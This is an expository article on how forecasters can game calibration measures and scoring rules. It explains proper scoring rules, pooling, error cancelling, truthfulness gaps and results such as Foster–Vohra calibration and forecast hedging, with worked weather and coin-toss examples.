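# Strategic manipulation of probability forecasts, and how calibration methods defend against it

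## Calibration, scoring rules and the incentive to misreport

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather services, doctors and machine-learning systems all produce such forecasts, and the people who rely on them usually judge their quality by comparing past forecasts with what happened and computing a score. A forecaster who knows how the score works may be able to improve hers through strategic misreporting, which means announcing a probability other than the one she believes.

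A weather forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. Her employer fines her by the distance between her forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If she announces 70%, her fine is 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it does not, so she expects to pay 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she announces 100%, she pays nothing if it rains and 1 if it does not, so she expects to pay only 0.30. She therefore has an incentive to announce 100%, even though she believes 70%.

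Meteorologists have long known about the problem. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather.

### Calibration and how to measure it

In each round t from 1 to T, the forecaster announces a forecast v_t, and the outcome y_t is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The true probability p_t is the chance of the event given what is known so far, and a forecast equal to p_t is truthful. Much of the theory assumes an informed forecaster who knows p_t, so any departure from it is deliberate.

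A record of forecasts is calibrated if, for every value v that the forecaster used, the event happened in a fraction v of the rounds with that forecast. In the standard example, which Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, repeat, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Real records never fit exactly, so researchers use a calibration measure, meaning any rule that turns a record of forecasts and outcomes into a number for how miscalibrated it is. The best known is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

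ECE (total over T rounds) = Σ_v | Σ_{t: v_t = v} (y_t − v) |

The total expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum, over all forecast values, of the absolute difference between the number of events that happened and the number the forecasts implied. Suppose a forecaster announces 70% on ten days and it rains on six of them, then announces 20% on ten more days and it rains on four. The differences are |6 − 7| = 1 and |4 − 2| = 2, so the total ECE is 3. Many papers divide by the number of rounds, T, and report the average, here 3/20 = 0.15.

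Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded the channel's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States over 14 months. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain in 4,930 of its 17,338 same-day forecasts, but it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. That is about 270 times, compared with 986 if the forecasts had been calibrated. This gap adds roughly 715 to the total ECE, or about 0.04 per round across all the same-day forecasts. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90%, however, were well calibrated.

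A forecaster has many more ways to misreport when she sees each outcome before making the next forecast, because she can react to good or bad luck in her record so far. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) studies this sequential setting, of which daily weather forecasting is an example. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) studies the batch setting, in which she makes all T forecasts before seeing any outcome, as a radiologist might when rating a stack of scans before the first biopsy result comes back.

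### Squared error and proper scoring rules

The employer in the opening example could remove the temptation by squaring the distance. If the true probability is p and the forecaster announces v, her expected penalty is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = v² − 2pv + p
= (v − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast, and (v − p)² is zero only at v = p. The forecaster who believes 70% now expects to lose 0.21 if she announces 70% and 0.30 if she announces 100%. A penalty on single forecasts is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability, which is not the case for the absolute distance.

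Brier proposed squared error, which many authors call the Brier score. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. He calculated a score of 0.19 for ten actual forecasts from a period with three rainy days. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could have done no better than 0.42, by announcing 30% every time. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the rule by announcing only 0% and 100% is "fooling nobody but himself".

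### Splitting squared error into calibration and refinement

Squared error can also distinguish between forecasters who are equally well calibrated. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a climate where it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another announces 50% every day. Over any even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The first forecaster's squared error is 0 per day, and the second's is 0.25.

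The algebra of the previous section explains the difference. Take all the rounds with forecast v, and let ȳ be the fraction of them in which the event happened. The average squared error in those rounds is ȳ(1 − v)² + (1 − ȳ)v². This is the same expression as before with ȳ in place of p, so it equals (v − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ). Averaging over forecast values, with each value weighted by how often the forecaster used it, gives

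squared error = calibration part + refinement part.

The calibration part is the average squared gap between the forecast and the frequency that followed it, and it goes to zero exactly when ECE does. The refinement part is the variance of outcomes among rounds that received the same forecast. It is low when the forecaster has grouped similar rounds together, and it would stay the same if she relabelled every group with a different number. Foster and Hart identify expertise with this sorting. For example, if rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days, a forecaster who has noticed the pattern can separate days when a spell is about to continue from days when it is about to end, so each group has a low variance.

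A third forecaster in the alternating climate, who announces 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, shows that the two parts can move independently:

| Forecast on odd / even days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Squared error | ECE per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

The 75%/25% forecaster sorts the days perfectly and labels them badly. Her squared error is a quarter of the constant forecaster's, although by ECE she is much the worse of the two. Hartline and colleagues use the same three forecasts to explain why a calibration measure that rewards the truth looked hard to build. Moving from 50% halfway towards the actual outcomes brings every single forecast closer to what happened, and a proper scoring rule improves accordingly, but calibration gets worse before it gets better.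 (Checking odd and even days separately would expose the constant forecaster, and multicalibration, which requires calibration inside many groups at once, builds on that idea.)

### Truthful, complete and sound measures

Squared error already makes the truth the best report, but it is a poor measure of calibration, so there is reason to look for alternatives. Explaining why it is poor requires three definitions.

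A calibration measure is truthful if no misreport can make its expected value lower than truthful forecasting does, whatever process generates the outcomes. In the sequential setting, misreports include strategies that respond to past outcomes. Under an approximately truthful measure, the truthful forecaster's expected error may exceed the lowest achievable by at most a stated factor or margin. Truthfulness alone is a weak requirement, since a measure that is zero for every record is perfectly truthful but uninformative, as Haghtalab and colleagues point out.

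Requiring completeness and soundness rules out such measures. A measure is complete if the error per round for correct forecasts approaches zero as the record grows, and sound if the error per round for wrong forecasts does not.

Squared error fails completeness. Suppose a forecaster announces 50% for every toss of a fair coin, which is the best anyone can do. Her penalty is 0.25 per toss, or 2,500 after 10,000 tosses. Someone who announced 0% every time would expect a total of 5,000, only twice as much. Under ECE, the truthful forecaster's penalty comes only from chance variation in the number of heads, which will differ from 5,000 by about 40 on average. Her expected total is therefore about 40, or 0.004 per round, against about 5,000 for the forecaster who announced 0%. Haghtalab and colleagues show that every nontrivial proper scoring rule has the same defect as squared error. Such a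 rule penalises some outcome at some forecast strictly between 0 and 1. When that forecast is the true probability, the outcome keeps occurring, so the total penalty grows in proportion to T.

This defect mattered in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), which compared almost 13 million rain forecasts from three providers. One provider, CustomWeather, forecast rain over 24-hour windows, while the others used 12-hour windows. Outcomes vary more over the longer window, so CustomWeather's squared error would be higher even if it were equally skilled. Bickel and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the squared error by the variance of the outcomes.

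The scorer cannot subtract the unavoidable part of squared error, p(1 − p), because the scorer sees only forecasts and outcomes, not p. Subtracting v(1 − v), the value implied by the forecast v, brings back the incentive to misreport, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would then get the best expected score by announcing 60%.

Definitions of completeness and soundness vary between papers, and this affects whether ECE meets them. Haghtalab and colleagues test a measure mainly on constant forecasts of identical coins, and ECE passes. Hartline and colleagues require vanishing error for every calibrated source of forecasts and outcomes, which makes plain ECE incomplete. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, a truthful forecaster will practically never announce the same number twice. ECE then compares each forecast with a single outcome of 0 or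 1, so the gap is at least 1/3 every time, however long the record.

Hartline and colleagues also make the soundness requirement stricter. The looser version allows a measure that checks only the overall average of the forecasts and any forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. In the alternating climate, that measure would give a perfect result to a forecaster who announced 25% on every rainy day and 75% on every dry day.

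Hartline and colleagues construct a calibration measure that is truthful, complete and sound in the batch setting. Gokul and colleagues prove that no such measure exists in the sequential setting, where a complete and sound measure can be at most approximately truthful.

### Three motives for misreporting

**Misreporting can make a forecaster look better calibrated.** The truthful forecaster of the coin tosses has an ECE of about 40 only because a finite record is noisy. A forecaster who hides or offsets that noise will look better than she does. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a doctor who estimates the risk that a tumour is malignant. If a hospital assesses the doctor with a measure that is not truthful, the doctor has a reason to misstate the risk, and the patient receives the distorted number. A truthful measure removes this motive by definition.

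**Passing as an expert without knowledge.** Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, by following a procedure that uses no meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test expertise by squared error and not by calibration alone. Squared error measures refinement as well as calibration, and an ignorant forecaster cannot fake refinement. The refinement part stays near 0.25 for everyone on fair coin tosses, and it falls only for someone who has found a real pattern.

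A forecaster may care less about her score than about what people do with the forecast. Viewers probably mind getting caught in unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need, so a broadcaster might announce a 20% chance of rain when it believes the chance is 5%. A proper scoring rule discourages this but may not prevent it. Under squared error, the exaggeration raises the expected penalty by (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225 per forecast, and a broadcaster that values its viewers' goodwill more than that will still exaggerate.

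The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts fit this pattern, but they do not prove the motive. Bickel and Kim trace the bias to the channel's procedures. Its meteorologists edited a verbal description such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the probabilities to match, apparently treating all chances below 30% as much the same. The channel also avoided 50% in its long-range forecasts. Eight days ahead, it issued 95 forecasts of 50% and 4,082 of 60%, but human forecasters rarely changed forecasts that far out. Miscalibration in a forecast record is therefore weak evidence of strategic misreporting.

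A well-calibrated forecast can also be strategic. In the alternating climate, suppose that people carry an umbrella whenever the forecast is 40% or more. An umbrella seller who knows the pattern can announce 50% every day, so that people carry umbrellas on every dry day too, and still have a calibration error of zero.

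## How an informed forecaster looks better calibrated by misreporting

A forecaster who cares only about her calibration record can gain by misreporting, even when she knows the true probability of every event. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made this point in 1985 in terms of reference classes, the sets of cases whose frequencies a forecaster uses as probabilities for the case at hand. A forecaster who respects all her evidence uses only cases that match the present one in everything relevant she knows. Such a class is usually small, and frequencies in small classes vary a lot by chance, so the frequency in a larger, more mixed class is easier to predict. A calibration score measures only how well an announced number matches the frequency among the cases that received it, and the forecaster decides which cases those are. She can therefore improve her expected score by pretending to know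 less than she does and announcing the frequency of the larger class. Seidenfeld concluded that a calibration score is improper in the short run.

He did not think that a longer record would make calibration a good test. Forecasters who see each outcome as they go, and whose probabilities are coherent (they obey the laws of probability), are almost certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. Two such forecasters can disagree about tomorrow and both be almost certain of this, so long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one opinion to the other.

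Over a short run, a forecaster can lower her expected ECE by misreporting. For example, a forecaster must predict rain on 20 days, and she knows that the chance is 40% on ten of them and 60% on the other ten. If she announces those numbers, the count of rainy days in each group will miss its expected value by 1.20 on average, so her expected total ECE is 2.41. If she announces 50% on all 20 days, extra rainy days in one group often offset a shortage in the other, and her expected total ECE falls to 1.72. But her expected squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.25 per day.

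### Pooling

The forecaster in this example is pooling, which means giving one shared forecast to events whose true probabilities differ. Pooling lowers ECE far more when every event has its own probability. In the earlier case, where true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the truthful forecaster's average ECE is at least 1/3 per round. Hartline and colleagues compare her with someone who announces 50% every time. Because all the rounds then share one forecast value, the constant forecaster's average ECE is only the chance error in a single overall frequency, which shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds.

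The usual remedy is binning. An analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into k equal bins and compares the sum of the forecasts in each bin with the number of events in those rounds. Each bin contains many rounds, so the truthful forecaster's error shrinks as the number of rounds, T, grows. It shrinks like √(k/T), however, because chance variation adds to her error in every bin she uses, while the constant forecaster uses only one. The expected totals for 10,000 rounds are roughly as follows.

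| Forecaster | ECE, exact values | ECE, 100 bins | ECE, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4,800 | 230 | 80 |
| Always 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always 51% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The forecaster who always announces 51% is uninformative, and she is also miscalibrated because the events happen half the time. She still looks better calibrated than the truthful forecaster when forecasts are grouped into 100 bins. Coarser bins reduce the truthful forecaster's disadvantage, but they also let errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so an analyst who uses very few bins will miss real miscalibration.

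The choice of bins can also change the ranking of forecasters who are not trying to game the measure. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, evaluated many versions of one image classifier, trained on different parts of the CIFAR-100 collection of labelled pictures. They used a standard binned error that compares the probability a classifier gives its top label with how often that label is right. When they switched from 2,000 bins to 5, the relationship between this error and the classifiers' predictive quality reversed, although the forecasts had not changed. The relationship kept its direction under truthful errors that they constructed. Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to using a measure that is not truthful. Their comparison covers one architecture and one dataset, but they cite earlier experiments in which the number of bins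 also changed which models looked better calibrated.

### Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration

ECE has a further weakness that makes pooling attractive: it treats 50% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts. Researchers have proposed measures that change only gradually when a forecast changes slightly. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced the smooth calibration error in 2008:

smooth calibration error (total over T rounds) = max_f Σ_t f(v_t)(y_t − v_t)

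The maximum is over functions f that assign each forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, where the weights of two forecasts can differ by no more than the forecasts themselves. Without this restriction, the maximum would equal total ECE, because f could assign 1 to every forecast value with too many events and −1 to every value with too few. Suppose the count of events is one too high at 50% and one too low at 50.1%. Total ECE is then 2, but the smooth calibration error is at most 0.001, because the two weights can differ by at most 0.001 and the errors almost cancel.

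The distance from calibration, which Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make the record perfectly calibrated:

distance from calibration (total over T rounds) = min_q Σ_t |v_t − q_t|

Here q ranges over all sequences of forecasts that would have been perfectly calibrated for the outcomes that occurred. If a forecaster announces 50% for 10,000 coin tosses and 5,040 come up heads, changing every forecast to 50.4% makes them perfectly calibrated, for a total change of 10,000 × 0.004 = 40. The distance is always at least half the smooth calibration error.

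These measures shrink the reward for pooling without removing it. Hartline and colleagues prove that if a forecaster replaces all her forecasts by their average, then ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error and distance from calibration never go up, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. The proof compares each measure with the overall imbalance, meaning the absolute difference between the number of events and the sum of the forecasts. When every forecast is the same, each of these measures equals the overall imbalance. When the forecasts differ, none of them can be smaller:

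- ECE and binned ECE add up the absolute imbalances of separate groups, and that sum is at least the absolute value of the total.
- The smooth calibration error allows the same weight, 1 or −1, for every forecast, and one of those choices gives the overall imbalance.
- Perfectly calibrated forecasts must add up to the number of events, so repairing the record requires a total change at least as large as the overall imbalance.

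Averaging leaves the sum of the forecasts unchanged, so it cannot increase the overall imbalance. A forecaster who pools this way therefore cannot worsen her calibration score.

Hartline and colleagues analyze two independent events with true probabilities of 25% and 75%. The table gives the smooth calibration error per event.

| Outcomes | Chance | Announce 50%, 50% | Announce 25%, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
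| Neither happens | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both happen | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the likelier one | 9/16 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Only the less likely one | 1/16 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Expected error | | 0.1875 | 0.2344 |

The truthful forecaster has a positive error, and the pooling forecaster has none, even when only the likelier event happens, which is the closest the outcomes can come to the truthful forecasts. The truthful forecaster's expected error is 25% higher than the pooling forecaster's. Under ECE, the truthful forecaster's expected error would be 0.375, twice the pooling forecaster's.

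Hartline and colleagues note that smooth calibration error is approximately truthful in the batch setting, so no misreport can reduce the expected error by more than a constant factor. There is no such limit when the forecaster sees outcomes as she makes her forecasts.

### Error cancelling

A forecaster in the sequential setting knows whether more or fewer events have occurred so far than her forecasts implied. She can then misreport a later forecast to offset the imbalance, which is called error cancelling. Researchers had already noticed that a forecaster can lower her ECE by reacting to the past, and Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant had used the idea in 2021 in a proof technique they called "sidestepping".

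Haghtalab and colleagues adapt one of Qiao and Valiant's examples. The rounds come in blocks of three. The outcome of the first round is a fair coin toss, the event in the second round never happens, and the event in the third always happens. The forecaster knows this, so her truthful forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%, but she can look better calibrated by misreporting.

| Round in block | Outcome | Truthful forecast | Strategic, if the toss gave 1 | Strategic, if the toss gave 0 |
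|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 or 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Third | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

She announces 50% for the toss, as a truthful forecaster would. If the event happens, she needs a non-event at 50% to balance it, so she announces 50% in the second round, when she knows the event will not happen. If the event does not happen, she instead announces 50% in the third round, when she knows it will. Every block therefore puts one event and one non-event under the 50% forecast, and her other forecast, 0% or 100%, is correct.

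Over 30,000 rounds there are 10,000 coin tosses, so the truthful forecaster's expected total ECE is about 40, as in the previous section's coin example. The strategic forecaster's total is 0 however the coins fall. The smooth calibration error gives the same two results, because the truthful forecaster's only imbalance is at 50%. The distance from calibration is also 0 for the strategic forecaster and at least half the imbalance for the truthful one.

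Misreporting makes the strategic forecaster less accurate. A truthful forecaster loses 0.25 in squared error on each toss and nothing on the other two rounds, which averages 1/12 per round. The strategic forecaster loses 0.25 on the toss and another 0.25 on the round she misreports, so her average is 1/6, twice as much. In the earlier decomposition, her calibration part is zero and her refinement part has doubled, because she gives some certain events the same forecast as the coin tosses. Her readers see a forecast of 50% on 10,000 rounds when she knows the outcome.

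### Truthfulness gaps

Haghtalab and colleagues use examples like this one to compare calibration measures. A measure has a truthfulness gap from α to β if, for some process, a strategy has an expected total error of at most α while truthful forecasting has one of at least β. They find large gaps in all established measures that are complete and sound.

| Calibration measure | Some strategy achieves | Truthful forecasting incurs at least |
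|---|---|---|
| ECE, maximum swap regret | 0 | a constant times T |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration, interval calibration error, Laplace-kernel calibration error | 0 | a constant times √T |
| U-calibration error | a constant | a constant times √T |

ECE has the largest possible gap between truthful and strategic forecasters because a forecaster can combine pooling with error cancelling. Suppose each toss in the three-round blocks uses a coin with a different probability of heads, always between 25% and 75%. The truthful forecaster announces a new number for each toss and is off by at least 0.25 every time, so over 30,000 rounds her total ECE is at least 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500. The strategic forecaster announces 50% for every toss, then offsets the result as before and finishes with a total ECE of 0.

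Maximum swap regret is the largest loss that people using the forecasts could have avoided, across all suitably bounded proper scoring rules, by replacing each forecast value with a better one in hindsight. Its average per round lies between the square of the average ECE and twice the average ECE, so the total is 0 for the strategic forecaster and grows in proportion to T for the truthful one.

The measures in the second row all allow errors at nearby forecasts to offset each other to some extent. For interval calibration error, the analyst chooses the bins. Each forecast adds a penalty for the width of its bin, and the measure uses the bins that give the lowest total. In the original three-round example, no choice of bins helps the truthful forecaster. Her forecasts of 0% and 100% are always correct, so they have no errors to offset the imbalance at 50%. A bin that joined 50% to either of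 them would cover at least half the range, so its penalty would grow in proportion to T. Her error therefore stays at about √T. Laplace-kernel calibration error resembles smooth calibration error, with a different restriction on how quickly the weights can vary. U-calibration, which compares the forecasts with the best constant forecast in hindsight, requires a different example.

Proper scoring rules, which are also in the comparison, have no gap, but they are not complete, as the previous section explained. Another measure in the comparison adds √T to every forecaster's smooth calibration error. Truthful forecasting never has an expected smooth calibration error above a constant times √T, and with the addition no forecaster can score below √T, so truthful forecasting is always within a constant factor of the best strategy. But a forecaster who correctly announces 0% or 100% every time would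 still get an error of √T. Haghtalab and colleagues require a complete measure to give her exactly 0, so they reject this one too. Their own measure, which computes the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the rounds, is complete, sound and approximately truthful.

### Gains on ordinary sequences

A single process on which misreporting lowers the expected calibration error is enough to show a truthfulness gap, but few real processes alternate between coin tosses and certainties. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore also prove a more general result about sequences of independent events. Suppose the forecaster knows all T probabilities in advance, and they all stay at least some fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Her expected smooth calibration error grows at least in proportion to √T if she reports truthfully, but she can keep it below a constant times (log T)^1.5 by misreporting strategically.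 The same rates apply to the distance from calibration.

The truthful forecaster's error is large because the smooth calibration error is never less than the overall imbalance. For independent events, the number that happen has a standard deviation of √(Σ p_t(1 − p_t)), which is proportional to √T when the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. An imbalance of about that size arises by chance, and the truthful forecaster does nothing to correct it.

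The strategic forecaster corrects it with small misreports. The method extends one that Mingda Qiao and Letian Zheng developed for fair coins, which is easiest to follow with numbers:

1. The forecaster has 10,000 tosses to predict. She announces 50% for the first 5,000, and suppose 2,535 come up heads, a surplus of 35.
2. She raises her forecast to about 53.7%. Of the extra 3.7 points, 0.7 would be enough to use up the surplus over the remaining 5,000 tosses on average, and the other 3 are a margin against further bad luck.
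3. Heads still come up half the time, so the surplus falls by about 0.037 per toss. After roughly 940 tosses it is close to zero.
4. She stops there and begins again at 50% with the 4,060 or so tosses that are left.

Her record now has about 35 heads too many at 50% and about 35 too few at 53.7%. Under total ECE, these errors would add up to about 70, so she would have done better to tell the truth. Under the smooth calibration error, the weights of the two forecasts can differ by at most 0.037, so the errors nearly cancel. They contribute at most 0.037 × 35 ≈ 1.3, plus up to 1 for the surplus that remained when she stopped.

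Each pass uses at least half of the remaining rounds, so there are at most about log₂ T passes, or roughly 13 for 10,000 tosses. Haghtalab and colleagues show that each pass adds an expected error of at most a constant times √(log T), so the total expected error is at most a constant times (log T)^1.5.

The method changes when the probabilities vary. If the average probability in the first half of the remaining rounds differs clearly from the average over all of them, the forecaster announces a single number between the two. If the first half has the lower average, she will almost certainly have seen too few events for that forecast at the halfway point, and she would have seen too many by the end. The imbalance must therefore pass through zero somewhere in the second half, and she stops there. If the two averages are close, she does much the same as with the coins.

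This theorem makes it much harder to dismiss the problem as a quirk of contrived examples, but it assumes the forecaster has unusual foresight. She has to know the average probability of events far in the future, which is easy for coin tosses and impossible for next year's weather. The advantage of misreporting may also appear only in long records. After 100 rounds (T = 100), √T and (log T)^1.5 are both about 10 (with natural logs), so we can't tell from the growth rates alone that misreporting helps. After a million rounds they are 1,000 and about 51, ignoring the unknown constants.

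The misreports in the coin example are also much milder than those in the three-round blocks. Announcing 53.7% for a fair coin raises the expected squared error by only 0.0014 per toss, or about 1.3 over the 940 tosses. Someone relying on these forecasts to make decisions would lose very little, whereas in the three-round blocks they would be given a forecast of 50% when the outcome was certain.

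## How a forecaster with no knowledge passes calibration tests

The forecasters in the previous section knew the true probabilities and misreported them to improve their records. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also earn a good calibration record by choosing her forecasts partly at random. For any ε above zero, they found a procedure whose expected ECE per round is at most ε once the record is long enough. The guarantee holds for every sequence of rainy and dry days, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the procedure and has seen every past forecast, as long as he fixes each day's weather before seeing that day's random draw.

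### Why the forecasts must be random

If the forecaster doesn't randomize, the adversary can work out each forecast in advance. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a rule that defeats any such forecaster, which is to make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Forecasts below 50% then miss by more than 0.5, and all others miss by at least 0.5. Each forecast value is always followed by the same outcome, so the misses at that value add up instead of canceling, and the total ECE after T days is at least T/2. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the adversary can't predict which it will be, so he can't make it rain after one and stay dry after the other.

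The forecaster needs randomness because ECE treats nearby forecasts as unrelated. Suppose a forecaster facing this adversary alternates between 50% and 49.9% for a million days. She gets 500,000 dry days at 50% and 500,000 rainy days at 49.9%, for a total ECE of about 500,500. But raising every 49.9% to 50% would make her perfectly calibrated, so her distance from calibration is at most 500. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a procedure that uses no randomness and keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 after T days on every sequence, or 2,001 after a million days. So under smoothed measures, an ignorant forecaster can pass even if the adversary sees her forecast before he chooses the weather.

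### Hart's minimax proof

Sergiu Hart found a short proof of the Foster–Vohra theorem in 1995 and later wrote it up in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022). He treats forecasting as a game of T rounds in which the forecaster wants a low total ECE and the adversary wants a high one. The forecaster may announce only multiples of 1/m, which keeps the game finite. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies, so she can guarantee the same expected error whether she or the adversary commits to a randomised strategy first.

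1. Swap the order of play. The adversary now reveals his strategy first, including the odds he will use after every possible history, so each day the forecaster can calculate the true probability p_t.
2. She announces p_t, rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/m.
3. Her miss splits into two parts: y_t − v_t = (p_t − v_t) + (y_t − p_t). The first part is bias from rounding. It is at most 1/m per round, so it adds at most T/m to the total ECE.
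4. The second part is chance noise. Over n rounds with the same forecast, it adds up to about √n at most. With about m forecast values sharing T rounds, the total noise is greatest when each value gets T/m rounds, and it then comes to m × √(T/m) = √(mT).
5. Her expected total ECE is therefore at most about T/m + √(mT). By the minimax theorem, some randomised strategy guarantees the same bound when she has to commit first and knows nothing about the adversary's plans.

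For T = 1,000,000, the bound depends on the grid as follows.

| m | Bias, T/m | Noise, √(mT) | Total | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 103,162 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 32,623 | 0.033 |

Both terms are about twice as large as they need to be, because rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/m is off by at most 1/(2m) and the standard deviation of the noise is at most √n/2. The guarantee for m = 100 can therefore be tightened to about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. In general, the two terms balance when m is near T^(1/3), which makes the total proportional to T^(2/3) and the error per round proportional to T^(−1/3).

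The true probabilities appear only in the imaginary game where the adversary commits first, and the forecaster never learns them in the real game. The proof's practical drawback, as Foster and Hart point out in *Calibeating*, is that it shows a suitable strategy exists without constructing one.

### Forecast hedging

For yes/no events, Foster and Hart do construct one, and it is simple enough to carry out by hand. The forecaster uses the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. For each value, she records the gap between how often it rained after that forecast and the forecast itself. Each day she does the following:

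1. If some value has a gap of zero, or she has never used it, she announces it.
2. Otherwise she looks for two neighbouring values where the lower has a positive gap (too much rain) and the higher has a negative gap (too little). Such a pair always exists, because a nonzero gap must be positive at 0% and negative at 100%, so the sign changes somewhere in between.
3. She picks one of the two at random, giving each a probability proportional to the size of the other's gap.

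Suppose N = 10, and it has rained on 36% of the days with a 30% forecast and 38% of the days with a 40% forecast. The gaps are +0.06 and −0.02, so she announces 30% with probability 1/4 and 40% with probability 3/4.

This works because the past gap at the announced value, multiplied by today's miss, has the same small expected value whether or not it rains. The product is negative when today's miss offsets the gap and positive when it adds to it. If it rains, the expected product is 1/4 × 0.06 × 0.7 − 3/4 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0015. If it stays dry, it is −1/4 × 0.06 × 0.3 + 3/4 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.0015, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing rain over dry weather or the reverse. The expected product is small because the two forecasts are only 0.1 apart, and a finer grid makes it smaller.

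Foster and Hart prove that the long-run ECE per round is at most 1/(2N), which is 0.05 here. No procedure can guarantee less on this grid, because if it rains at random on 5% of days, the closest available forecasts, 0% and 10%, are both off by 0.05.

In this procedure, a forecaster who does not know the probabilities offsets her past errors with new ones. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting" rather than forecasting, because she attends only to her past record. They also think that hedging might help explain why good calibration is so common. For example, FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections and sports, had given 107,962 forecasts of about 10% by June 2019, and the events happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart do not claim that such forecasters hedge consciously, but they propose checking whether current errors tend to balance past ones.

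### How small the error can be

Researchers still do not know the lowest ECE that a forecaster can guarantee. The table lists the main bounds on the total error and their values for a million rounds, ignoring the unknown constants.

| Result | Growth rate | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee, Foster and Vohra (1998) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Best explicit guarantee (2026) | T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
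| Best lower bound (2024) | T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Lower bound, Qiao and Valiant (2021) | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Lower bound from fair coin tosses | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The upper bound stayed at T^(2/3) for over two decades, until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered it to T^(2/3−ε) for some unspecified ε above zero. The paper also uses the imaginary game in which the forecaster knows the true probability, but here she cancels some of the bias that rounding creates. For example, if it has rained too often on days when she announced 40%, she can announce 40% on a day when the true probability is lower.

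Dagan and colleagues study this through a board game that Qiao and Valiant invented for their lower bound. The board is a row of cells, each standing for a small range of probabilities. A plus sign in a cell marks an uncorrected surplus of events at that forecast, and a minus sign marks a shortage. In each round, the opponent chooses an empty cell. The forecaster may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right, and must then put a sign in it. The opponent wants as many signs as possible to survive. Dagan and colleagues let the opponent reuse cells that have been emptied. They prove that the forecaster can still keep the number of signs after n rounds on n cells below a constant times n^(1−ε), which gives a calibration error of order T^(2/3−ε/18).

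Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, found a better way to place the signs and obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. Both results rely on the minimax step, so neither provides an efficient forecasting method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient method that also beats T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues also proved the best lower bound, which holds even when the outcomes don't depend on the forecasts, as with the weather.

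Ji and Gu prove that the lowest smooth calibration error a forecaster can guarantee grows in proportion to √T, as does the lowest distance from calibration. Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove this, because a forecaster can cancel her errors on them with little added error, as the previous section explained. Ji and Gu instead use an adversary who makes cancelling add more error. When it has rained more often than the forecasts implied, he raises the chance of rain above 50%, so she has to forecast an even higher chance to work off the surplus. He does the reverse after a shortage. Her forecasts become too extreme in both directions, which increases the smooth calibration error. If she lets the surplus or shortage reach √T/3, he spends the rest of the game repeating whichever outcome stops it from shrinking.

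### Why adding more checks does not help

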